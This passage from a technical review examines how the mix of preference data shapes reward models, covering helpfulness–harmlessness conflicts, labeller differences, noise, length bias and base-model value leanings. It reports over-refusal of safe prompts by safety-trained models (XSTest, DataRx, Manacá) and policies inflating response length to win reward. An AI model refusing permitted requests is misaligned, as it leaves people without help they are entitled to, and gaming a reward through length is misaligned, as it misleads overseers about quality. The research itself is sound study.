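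The table shows average accuracy on some of the tasks. XSTest contains unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and safe prompts that resemble them. AlpacaEval pairs a strong answer with a weak one. The LLMBar test in the table pairs a correct answer with one written for a similar question, and this second answer often looks better than it is.

| Test | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Combined model |
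|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Average of the two XSTest rows | 51.4% | 52.2% | 75.0% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, answers to a similar question | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

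The specialists behave much as the 2022 sweep would predict. One nearly always prefers an answer and the other nearly always prefers a refusal, whatever the prompt. Only the combined model has learned much about when to refuse. Averaged over both halves of XSTest, it scores 75%, while each specialist is barely better than chance. RM-Bench's safety tasks show the same pattern, with averages of 71% for the combined model and 50% and 54% for the specialists. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that combined models often do worse than specialists. That is true when each row of results is read separately, but a model that always prefers refusals gets full marks on one half of XSTest and none on the other.

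The harmlessness specialist seems to score helpful-looking responses low in general. It prefers the weak answer in 82% of the easy AlpacaEval pairs, and the same tendency would help it on LLMBar, where the wrong answers look helpful. This is a simpler explanation of the LLMBar result than Tanwar and Atanasova's, which is that harmlessness training makes models more robust to answers that only look helpful.

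The study used only one mixture of 161,000 comparisons, which matches the full HH-RLHF data. By Bai and colleagues' counts, about 73% of that is helpfulness data. On the 17 helpfulness tasks, the combined model closely resembles the helpfulness specialist. Its accuracy differs from that specialist's by an average of 2.3 percentage points per task, and from the harmlessness specialist's by 29 points. On the eight safety tasks, it resembles neither. It comes close to the harmlessness specialist on offensive requests but falls far short of it on dangerous ones, perhaps because a dangerous request often reads like an ordinary how-to question. With a larger share of harmlessness data, the model might refuse more dangerous requests, but it might also answer fewer of the safe XSTest prompts. Measuring this tradeoff would require testing more than one mixture.

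### What the retention scores measure

Tanwar and Atanasova define *behavioural retention* as the fraction of test items that the combined model got right, out of those that at least one specialist got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the safety tasks. They interpret this as a sign that many behaviours are lost in joint training.

Much of the apparent loss follows from how retention is defined. Suppose two specialists disagree about every pair and each is right half the time. On each pair, one of them is right, so a combined model that copied either specialist perfectly would have a retention of 0.5. To reach 1, it would have to match the right specialist on every pair, which neither specialist's training teaches.

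The specialists in this study disagree so often that retention is close to accuracy. The combined models got about 50% of items right on the helpfulness tasks and 61% on the safety tasks. The helpfulness specialists averaged only 51% on the helpfulness tasks, so joint training lowered accuracy there by about one percentage point, far less than one would expect from a retention of 0.57. Retention on the LLMBar test in the table was 0.24, but the helpfulness specialists got only 23% of those items right.

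The combined model did lose accuracy on refusals. On Do Not Answer, a set of requests that models should decline, accuracy fell from 89% for the harmlessness specialist to 31% for the combined model. On dangerous requests, it fell from 96% to 42%. The combined models' scores also clustered more tightly around zero than the specialists' scores, even on items where the combined models preferred the right response. One would expect training on opposed labels to narrow the gaps between scores.

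### Do the two objectives compete inside the model?

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the internal source of the conflict. In each reward model, they ranked the neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward layers) by average activation on the relevant training data, set the top 10% to zero, and tested the model again. In the harmlessness specialist, this lowered accuracy on the safety tasks by about 12 percentage points and slightly raised it on the helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness specialist, it lowered accuracy on the helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on the safety tasks by about 5. They conclude that these neurons help with the objective their model was trained on and interfere with the other one.

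Switching off random neurons had less effect, so the chosen neurons clearly matter. The evidence that they suppress the other objective is weaker. In the average results for each task, every change of ten points or more moved accuracy towards chance, in all three kinds of model. The harmlessness specialist's accuracy on the safe XSTest prompts rose from 6% to 33%, while its accuracy on the unsafe ones fell from 99% to 71%. Any damage that made the scores noisier would have this effect, because a model that is almost always wrong improves when its answers become more random.

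The top neurons of the two specialists overlapped by about 50% (the neurons in both sets as a fraction of those in either), compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Some of this overlap may come from the base model both specialists started from, since neurons that were already highly active could stay that way after either kind of training. When the researchers switched off the shared neurons in the combined model, average accuracy fell by 10 points on the safety tasks and 4.4 on the helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons that only one specialist relied on changed either average by at most about one point.

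They then copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the combined model, one specialist at a time. A score of +1 means both copies moved accuracy on a task in the same direction, and −1 means they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on the safety tasks, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On the helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is almost no pattern. The two objectives therefore seem to pull the same neurons in different directions, at least in small models and when the choice is whether to refuse.

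### Does the conflict fade in larger models?

In the same study, the combined SmolLM2 model's shortfall against the average of its two specialists shrank as model size increased. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, the shortfall was about 6 percentage points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The combined model had more training data than either specialist, so a lack of data can't explain the gap. In the 2022 sweep, too, the smallest models were the most sensitive. GPT-2 didn't show this trend. Its shortfalls were 4.8, 3.5 and 5.9 points from the smallest model to the largest, though results for the largest varied a lot between seeds.

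On borderline prompts, the larger combined SmolLM2 models were much better at preferring refusals when refusal was right, but hardly any better at recognising when it was wrong. As model size increased, accuracy on the unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 70% to 90% to 98%, while accuracy on the safe prompts that resemble them went from 66% to 67% to 68%. If that pattern continues at larger sizes, a test on the datasets' own held-out comparisons, like the one in 2022, would make large models look less sensitive to the mixture than they are on borderline prompts. We can't tell whether it does continue from three models of one family, trained on one mixture.

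As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the full sweep on newer large reward models or with a different safety dataset. The closest work on reward models varies something other than the shares. For example, *SAFER* (2025) describes reward models with one and three billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 comparisons from two newer safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Its experiments corrupt or clean up selected comparisons but do not vary the balance between safety and helpfulness data.

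Researchers have varied the amount of safety data more often when training policies directly. In *Equilibrate RLHF*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on about 260,000 general comparisons plus either 20,000 or 60,000 safety comparisons (about 7% or 19% of the total). With 20,000, average scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within half a point of their starting values. With 60,000, they were about 8 points lower, while the rate of safe responses to difficult real-world prompts was about 7 points higher than with 20,000. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons might not reveal this loss of general ability.

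Other policy experiments show that more safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) reports the effects of varying the share of safety data in three models of similar size. Safer behaviour generally came with more refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). In some cases, though, adding safety data made harmful prompts succeed more often. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to the narrow range of risks in the selected examples.

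*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language model with one billion parameters, trained to imitate example responses. When its developers added many more refusal examples but kept the amount of general data fixed, general data fell from about 49% to 11% of the mix and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the over-refusal, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of helpful answers to such requests.

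## How do skill, labeller, quality and style differences between sources matter?

Helpfulness and harmlessness data have opposite effects on one trait, willingness to answer. Developers also combine sources that differ in other ways. One may cover a skill such as summarising, another may come from unpaid voters, and another may contain many careless labels. Changing such a source's share of the data sometimes reverses what the reward model favours and sometimes has almost no effect.

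### Skills on separate prompts

Bai and colleagues tested a skill, summarization, in the same 2022 project as their helpfulness and harmlessness sweep. They rewrote each item in a public set of summary comparisons as a conversation in which a person asks for a summary of an article. They then trained reward models on the summary data alone, on their assistant data alone, and on both. Large models trained on both were no less accurate on either kind of test than large models trained on that kind of data alone. Bai and colleagues concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unusual.

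The local share described earlier explains part of this. A request to summarise an article resembles little else in the assistant data, so the summaries supply nearly all the training signal on such requests, whatever their overall share. But separate prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's harmful prompts also looked different from its ordinary ones, yet a model trained only on harmlessness data still favoured refusals on harmless requests. Summaries presumably avoid this problem because learning to pick the better one teaches no habit that the assistant labellers would dislike. The test used only one mixture, so we don't know how small the summaries' share could become before accuracy on them fell.

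Later tests with code and mathematics mostly use policies instead of reward models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used DPO with fixed settings to train the same models on each of five public datasets. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58% to 71%, but lowered its score on a test of science questions from 55% to 45%. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about as much on HumanEval, and none of its other scores fell by more than three points. Training only on a source that covers a single skill can therefore damage other skills, though how much depends on the model.

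The damage disappeared when Djuhera and colleagues trained the Llama model on UltraMix, a mixture of 190,000 comparisons selected from all five datasets. The model scored 69% on HumanEval and 59% on the science questions, keeping most of the gain in coding and also improving on the science test.

The right share for each skill is harder to determine. The first version of UltraMix had 170,000 comparisons and did worse on code and instruction following than TuluDPO, the best of the five datasets. Djuhera and colleagues added 17,000 comparisons and then another 3,000, and the Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 55.4 and then to 56.0. They attribute the gains to a better balance of tasks. But they describe the first addition as mathematics and code only, while in their table the shares of both fall, mathematics from 24.8% to 22.1% and code from 17.3% to 14.5%. The additions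 helped, but a developer can't tell from these figures which balance of tasks to aim for.

The number of comparisons doesn't by itself determine mathematics scores either. ORPO, another of the five datasets, has about 40,000 comparisons, 29% of them mathematics. TuluDPO is nearly seven times as large and 17% mathematics by the same count, so it has roughly four times as many mathematics comparisons. ORPO still produced better scores on school-level problems, while TuluDPO did better on competition problems.

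In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models separately on four public datasets, at several sizes. At every size, UltraFeedback gave the best results on RewardBench's chat tasks, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety. More data from the same source often didn't improve the scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 items from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. For a skill with its own recognisable prompts, having enough good examples seems to matter more than their share of the mix.

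### What different labellers reward

Differences between labellers are more likely to produce real conflicts, because several groups may judge the same kind of request. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find what a dataset rewards without deciding in advance what to look for.

The researchers first convert both responses in a comparison into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks each difference into about four active features out of a possible 32. A language model describes each feature in words, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail to predict when the feature is active. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with the difference in length held constant.

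Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results for five of them, in percentage points of win rate.

| Dataset | Who judged | Effect on a response's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Direct advice instead of a clarifying question +7; going along with violent or illegal requests −14; deflecting or expressing uncertainty −14 |
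| LMArena | Public voters on a chatbot comparison site | Headings, lists and bold text +19; avoiding sexual content −14; refusing −31 |
| PRISM | Annotators encouraged to raise contentious topics | Neutral, formal tone +9; asserting definite opinions −8; declining to give an opinion −14 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators with the same instructions as PRISM's | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset +17; emphasis on sustainability −34 |
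| Reddit | Reddit users | Anecdotes or encouragement +10; slang and informal language +7 |

The datasets differ most on refusals. Arena voters voted against them more strongly than against anything else, often when the refusal was a correct response to a toxic request, whereas HH-RLHF favours refusing violent and illegal requests. Jokes and informal language make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and in the Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that common mixtures of such datasets may contain contradictory signals.

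A rough calculation suggests that a reward model trained on a mixture of Arena and HH-RLHF data might turn against refusals once the Arena supplies about 20% of the mixture. A gap of 31 points means that a refusing response wins about 34.5% of the time in the Arena, compared with about 57% in HH-RLHF. Pooled labels then favour complying once the Arena supplies 31% of the comparisons in which the two responses differ in whether they refuse. Such comparisons make up 16% of the Arena data but only 9% of HH-RLHF, so the Arena reaches that 31% with a smaller share of the whole mixture. The real threshold could be quite different, because the Arena feature covers every kind of refusal and the HH-RLHF feature only some, and because a model that could tell the two sets of prompts apart might learn both standards.

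These results reflect each dataset's instructions and responses as well as its labellers. The preference for refusals in HH-RLHF comes partly from Anthropic's instructions to pick out harmful replies. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, so they differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, so they differ mostly in content. Giving Community Alignment a larger share of the mix would probably teach a reward model little about refusals, even if its annotators had strong views on them, because its responses seldom differ in whether they refuse.

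A reward model can also learn views that the labellers don't hold. Three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left politically, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the 34-point penalty on sustainability. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that the responses brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. A reward model might still penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant, and would be more likely to if this dataset made up a larger share of the training mix.

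The Arena data also show that a developer can sometimes correct one preference without changing how much of the mix each source supplies. A three-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original Arena labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the comparisons that most strongly contrasted a refusal with an unsafe answer, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other parts of the benchmark. Cutting the Arena's share would also have weakened the other preferences its voters express.

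In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF with one of seven human values, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to three datasets. "Wisdom and knowledge" made up 34% of HH-RLHF, 67% of a GPT-4 instruction dataset and 78% of WebGPT, a set of answers to questions. "Justice and human or animal rights" made up under 2% of each. Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets neglect civic and social values.

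But in HH-RLHF the preferred and rejected responses had almost identical profiles. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the preferred responses and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. The classifier read only the first 128 tokens of each item, which are often largely the prompt that both responses share, so the audit measures what people talked about rather than what the labels reward.

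Topic counts still help show how much each source contributes to the comparisons on a given topic. In an equal mixture of HH-RLHF and WebGPT, about 98% of the comparisons about justice and rights would come from HH-RLHF, because only 0.04% of WebGPT is about that topic. A figure this small is unreliable, since the classifier was right in only 84% of the cases that people checked, but the imbalance is probably large.

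Neither study isolates the effect of AI judges or includes a dataset labelled by subject experts. Djuhera and colleagues offer a limited comparison of human and AI labels by measuring how often a separate reward model agreed with each dataset's labels. It agreed with between 70% and 80% of the labels in both UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and HelpSteer, which relies on human ratings. The two sets of labels could still reflect different preferences, because they could disagree with the reward model in different ways.

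### Careless labels reduce a source's influence

Random mistakes weaken a source's preferences without reversing them, so the source needs a larger share of the mixture to prevail. In the earlier example with two sources, A ranks first if source 1's share is above 43%. If mistakes reverse 30% of source 1's labels, those labels favour A 66% of the time instead of 90%, and the share needed rises to 65%. Reward models trained on two mixtures with the same shares can therefore learn to reward different things if a source is noisier in one mixture than in the other.

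Shen and colleagues tested the effect of noise on single datasets by swapping the preferred and rejected responses at random. With 30% of labels swapped, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. They call the datasets extremely robust to noise, which is generous because guessing already gets half the comparisons right. A model whose accuracy drops from 65% to 57.6% keeps 88.6% of its original accuracy but loses about half its advantage over guessing.

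Shen and colleagues' results on confidence fit the calculation above better. As noise increased, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and did so sooner for HH-RLHF and the Arena data than for the other two datasets. They suspect that HH-RLHF contained more noise to begin with. If so, it has less influence in a mixture than its size implies.

They also measured how different the two responses in each comparison are, since a model may learn little from two nearly identical responses. HH-RLHF has many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on the more distinct pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

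Developers often respond to noise by selecting data, which usually changes the proportions too. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built the first Skywork dataset by keeping about 80,000 of about 378,000 comparisons. The Magpie collection, in which language models wrote the prompts and responses and a reward model ranked them, made up 93% of the original pool. The team worried that Magpie would outweigh the other sources, so they used the reward model's scores to keep only the top 30% of its mathematics and coding comparisons and the top 10% of its other comparisons. Magpie's share fell to 73%, and the combined share of the three smaller sources rose from 7% to 27%.

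Filtering the pool improved the reward model's RewardBench score only slightly. The version with eight billion parameters scored 86.9 with an older mixture of 700,000 comparisons from other sources, 91.8 with the full pool and 92.5 with the filtered selection. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing different sources, and filtering added less than a point here. The larger model showed the same pattern, with scores of 88.1, 92.6 and 93.8. Some training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, but removing most of the overlap raised the average scores slightly.

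Compared with the older mixture, the smaller model gained 20 points on the harder chat comparisons and lost two on ordinary chat. One likely reason for the gain is OffsetBias, a source whose rejected answers look good but contain errors. The harder comparisons test for much the same thing.

When the team added all the adversarial safety comparisons, general accuracy fell by more than safety accuracy rose. They then kept only the safety comparisons that an earlier version of the model already judged correctly, and safety accuracy improved with almost no drop in general accuracy. Comparisons that a model already gets right have a flatter loss, as explained earlier, so this filter also reduced the safety data's influence on the model. The comparisons it removed may have contained mistakes or conflicted with the other sources.

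*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took selection much further, collecting 40 million comparisons from more than 40 kinds of public source and keeping 26 million. Human annotators first verified a small set under a detailed protocol. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, using the verified ones as examples, and the team repeatedly looked for new data like the cases their current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, they had about a million comparisons. Reward models and language models then filtered the remaining millions without further human work.

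The team tested the parts of this process on earlier or smaller versions of the data:

- Adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not take the reward model past its starting score.
- Selection by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while selection by people raised it by 2.3.
- Human annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. With notes on what a good answer needed, they added 1.1. With search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol, they added 3.2.

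The last of these results is the closest thing here to evidence on expert labellers. It suggests that annotators' time and tools matter a great deal, though the use of separate batches of data in that test could alone have caused differences of up to 0.6 points.

The team also found that they could use many of the rejected comparisons by reversing their labels. Their best model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks after training on the 26 million selected comparisons and 88.6 when they added reversed ones. The resulting data follow the standard of the annotators and models that did the selecting, even where the original labellers disagreed. This corrects errors on factual questions, but on questions of taste or values it replaces one group's answer with another's, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the benchmark scores. This kind of curation therefore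 makes the shares of the original sources matter less and the choice of judge matter more.

UltraMix depends on a judge in the same way. Djuhera and colleagues kept a comparison if its prompt was well written, a reward model agreed with its label, and that model gave the preferred response a high enough score. The resulting dataset is 30% smaller than TuluDPO but produced higher average scores in all eight language models they tested, with gains of about 2.1 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen. The reward model had learned from a mixture of preference datasets, so UltraMix inherits some of that mixture's preferences. The reward model's agreement with a label is therefore evidence of quality only where its own preferences are sound.

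### Why changing the shares can't remove a preference for length

A preference for longer responses appears in sources that were labelled very differently. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer response is preferred in 56 to 63% of comparisons across open datasets. The figure comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which measured it in only three datasets. People judged the WebGPT answers, and site votes decided between the Stack Exchange answers. For RLCD, researchers prompted a language model to write one good and one bad response, so nobody judged the results.

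| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Same, after balancing lengths | Accuracy before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0%, 73.1% |

No mix of these three sources can bring the pooled figure down to 50%, because it is a weighted average of 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1. Equal shares give 59.5%, and using only WebGPT gives 55.7%. This is the case described earlier, in which all the sources agree and their shares can change only the size of the score gap. To cancel the preference for longer responses, a developer would need a source in which shorter responses win more often. If longer responses won only 20% of the time in that source, it would have to make up about 24% of a mixture with the Stack Exchange data.

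The correlations in the table measure how closely a reward model's scores track length across eight responses to the same prompt. They are high even for WebGPT, where the labels are least imbalanced, partly because a correlation reflects how consistently the scores follow length rather than how often the longer response wins. A reward model that learned only WebGPT's 55.7% win rate would score the longer response just 0.23 higher, but it would do so every time. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies an ideal policy's odds of writing the longer response by about ten.

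Training adds to the problem. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' confidence stayed near zero on most individual comparisons. The comparisons the models learned confidently were mostly ones where the longer response was labelled as better. When a model was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer response. Length seems to be an easy pattern to learn, and the models relied on it where the subtler reasons for a preference were hard to find.

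The last columns of the table show the results after the researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often within each dataset. The correlation between reward and length disappeared for WebGPT and Stack Exchange, but accuracy fell by about nine points for WebGPT and eight for Stack Exchange. In RLCD, the correlation barely changed, so balancing a dataset doesn't guarantee that rewards won't depend on length. Adding artificial comparisons, in which a response to the actual prompt beat a response to some other prompt, worked better overall. It lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. Wang and colleagues instead reduce style bias by giving each comparison its own weight, so comparisons from the same source can be weighted differently.

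When a reward model prefers longer responses, policies trained with it readily learn to write them. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model and compared responses of similar length from before and after training. Increased length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack Exchange. They also trained policies with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred these policies' responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for policies trained with the learned reward. Longer answers can be more informative, so some of the reward models' preference for length may be legitimate. The AI judges may also have favoured longer responses.

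Formatting behaves much like length. Movva and colleagues found that structured formatting beat plain paragraphs across the datasets they studied, even with length held constant. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points. They estimate that 18% of that dataset's annotators nonetheless prefer paragraphs. Changing the shares of whole datasets would not help this minority. The sources do disagree about informality. Reddit and Arena voters like it, while PRISM's annotators dislike it more than anything else in the cross-dataset comparison, so the shares of these sources could determine whether a reward model favours a casual tone.

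Careful selection can reduce style bias where changing the shares of sources cannot. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response is longer or has more elaborate formatting. The first Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of these comparisons right, and its successor, trained on the 26 million selected comparisons, got 86.5%. But the same data did much less for smaller models. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters got 90% on the easy part, where the better response has the more elaborate style, and 55% on the hard part, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 22 points for a Qwen model with eight billion parameters and 10.5 points for the newer Llama model, which is about the same size.

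## Which values come from the base model and not from the mixture?

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can still favour different things, because the comparisons only adjust what each base model already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. For example, after both were trained on the newer Skywork data, a Qwen-based reward model was about twice as sensitive to style as a Llama-based one of similar size.

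### Love, freedom and other one-word answers

The one-word test described earlier comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. For the question about "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom". Across ten public reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked the tokens.

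In their 2026 study of inherited values, Christian and colleagues tested whether this difference is systematic. They wrote 54 versions of the question for the same ten reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They took the agency words (such as "success") and communion words (such as "love") from a dictionary that psychologists had validated.

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "the worst thing", both differences reversed. The effect size (Cohen's d) was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the average ranks differed by about 0.4 times their typical spread, which statisticians usually call a medium effect.

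The reversal is important because the 2025 study found that reward models also tend to overvalue common words. A model that simply scored "freedom" highly as a word would rank it highly in answer to both questions. But Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst, so those differences may have little to do with values.

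The labels "agency" and "communion" are also relative, because even the Llama-based models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

We can't tell from the ten public models where the difference comes from, because they also differ in size and in their developers' data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same leaning in the language models themselves, by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. They found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned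 and the pretrained versions.

They also used DPO's formula for reward to compare the two language models. If p is a token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second, log q − log p is, up to scale, the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Rare tokens that neither model would ever write can have huge log ratios, so the researchers weighted each one by the token's average probability:

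½(p + q)(log q − log p)

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size. Some of that growth may only reflect larger models' greater confidence in their one-word answers, since the formula gives more weight to probable tokens. Larger reward models cope better with mixed data, but these results give no sign that they also avoid their base models' leanings.

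### Does more preference data remove the difference?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models in pairs, one from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and one from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained each model for two passes over the data in batches of 16, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The data were either 77,000 comparisons from Skywork or a sample of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 from Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000 comparisons and doesn't overlap with Skywork.

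In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 updates. It narrowed over the next few thousand updates, as the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The gap stopped closing about a third of the way through training, before the end of the first pass over the data, which takes about 4,800 updates. It changed little during the second pass.

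The choice between Skywork and Unified Feedback comparisons had little effect on the final gap, but more data narrowed it. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between the two base models takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. The larger runs also trained for longer. Training on 106,000 comparisons took about 13,000 updates, while training on 13,000 took about 1,600. Longer training may therefore explain part of the narrowing, although the plateau in the Skywork run suggests that repeating the same comparisons would do little to narrow the gap.

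The figure of 100,000 doesn't apply to every base model. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based ones. In the Skywork run, the Qwen models' leaning didn't weaken, and the gap between them and the other two remained after training on 106,000 comparisons.

A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. These models use the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), which keeps the base model's text-writing layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write. That penalty may well preserve the base model's leanings too, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few to close the gap under ordinary training. Low-rank adaptation might have a similar but weaker effect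 in the smaller runs, because it limits how much training can change a model.

### Why the comparisons leave room for the base model

Reward models can disagree even when their base models were pretrained on the same text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times on the same corpus, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 25 largest reward models were almost equally accurate, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. The preference comparisons had determined the scores for responses like those in the dataset, but not for many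 others.

A simple calculation shows how this relates to proportions. Suppose the base model pulls the score gap d between two answers towards a starting value d₀ with strength λ, and n comparisons bear on the choice between them, with a fraction q favouring the first answer. Training then settles where

n(σ(d) − q) = λ(d₀ − d)

Suppose two base models start at +1 and −1, the labels are split evenly, and training pulls each reward model toward its starting point with strength λ = 10. With no relevant comparisons, the two reward models stay 2 points apart. They end up 0.57 apart with 100 comparisons and 0.08 apart with 1,000. Real training has no explicit pull of this kind, but starting from the base model and stopping early should have a similar effect.

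In this calculation, n is the size of the dataset multiplied by the share of it that bears on the question. If only 0.1% of 100,000 comparisons are relevant, n is 100, and doubling either the dataset or that share cuts the gap from 0.57 to 0.33. Shares therefore determine both how far the data override the base model and the value of q that the reward model moves towards.

### What the training runs show about proportions

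Christian and colleagues varied the source and the amount of data, but not each source's share within a mixture. Neither dataset was built to teach a view on freedom and love, and probably few of the comparisons depend on anything similar. A mixture with many such comparisons could have a much larger effect.

Their main measure is also the gap between base models, which wouldn't change if one dataset pushed both reward models towards communion by the same amount. So a source could have a large effect on both models even though the source made little difference to the gap.

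Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in policies in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They measured how a model balances honesty against kindness when someone asks for an opinion of a bad cake, for instance. They trained models with every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two training methods. With either base model, UltraFeedback led to more weight on being informative and HH-RLHF to more weight on kindness. But the Qwen models still put more weight on being informative than the Llama models did, and the two never converged.

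Half of these runs used the same ready-made reward model for every dataset, so they are weak evidence about preference data. The other half used DPO, which avoids this problem, and in those runs the datasets had a clearer effect on kindness.

A leaning towards communion words in one-word answers may not predict kind answers. Qwen-based reward models leaned towards words like "love", but Qwen policies gave less weight to a listener's feelings than Llama policies did. The two studies used different model sizes and measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

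Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, offer more direct evidence that a dataset changes the values on which its preferred and rejected responses differ. They measured whether policies expressed support, opposition or neutrality on topics such as immigration and abortion. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected responses mostly took similar stances and differed in style. They report that training on these datasets changed the policies' stances very little. One method did raise support on climate change by 27 percentage points with UltraFeedback, but most changes were much smaller.

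They then had a language model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the supporting one as preferred. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model on these comparisons with DPO raised its support on immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, which it had rarely expressed before. A reinforcement learning method barely moved the model in either direction, so the result depends on the training method as well as the data.

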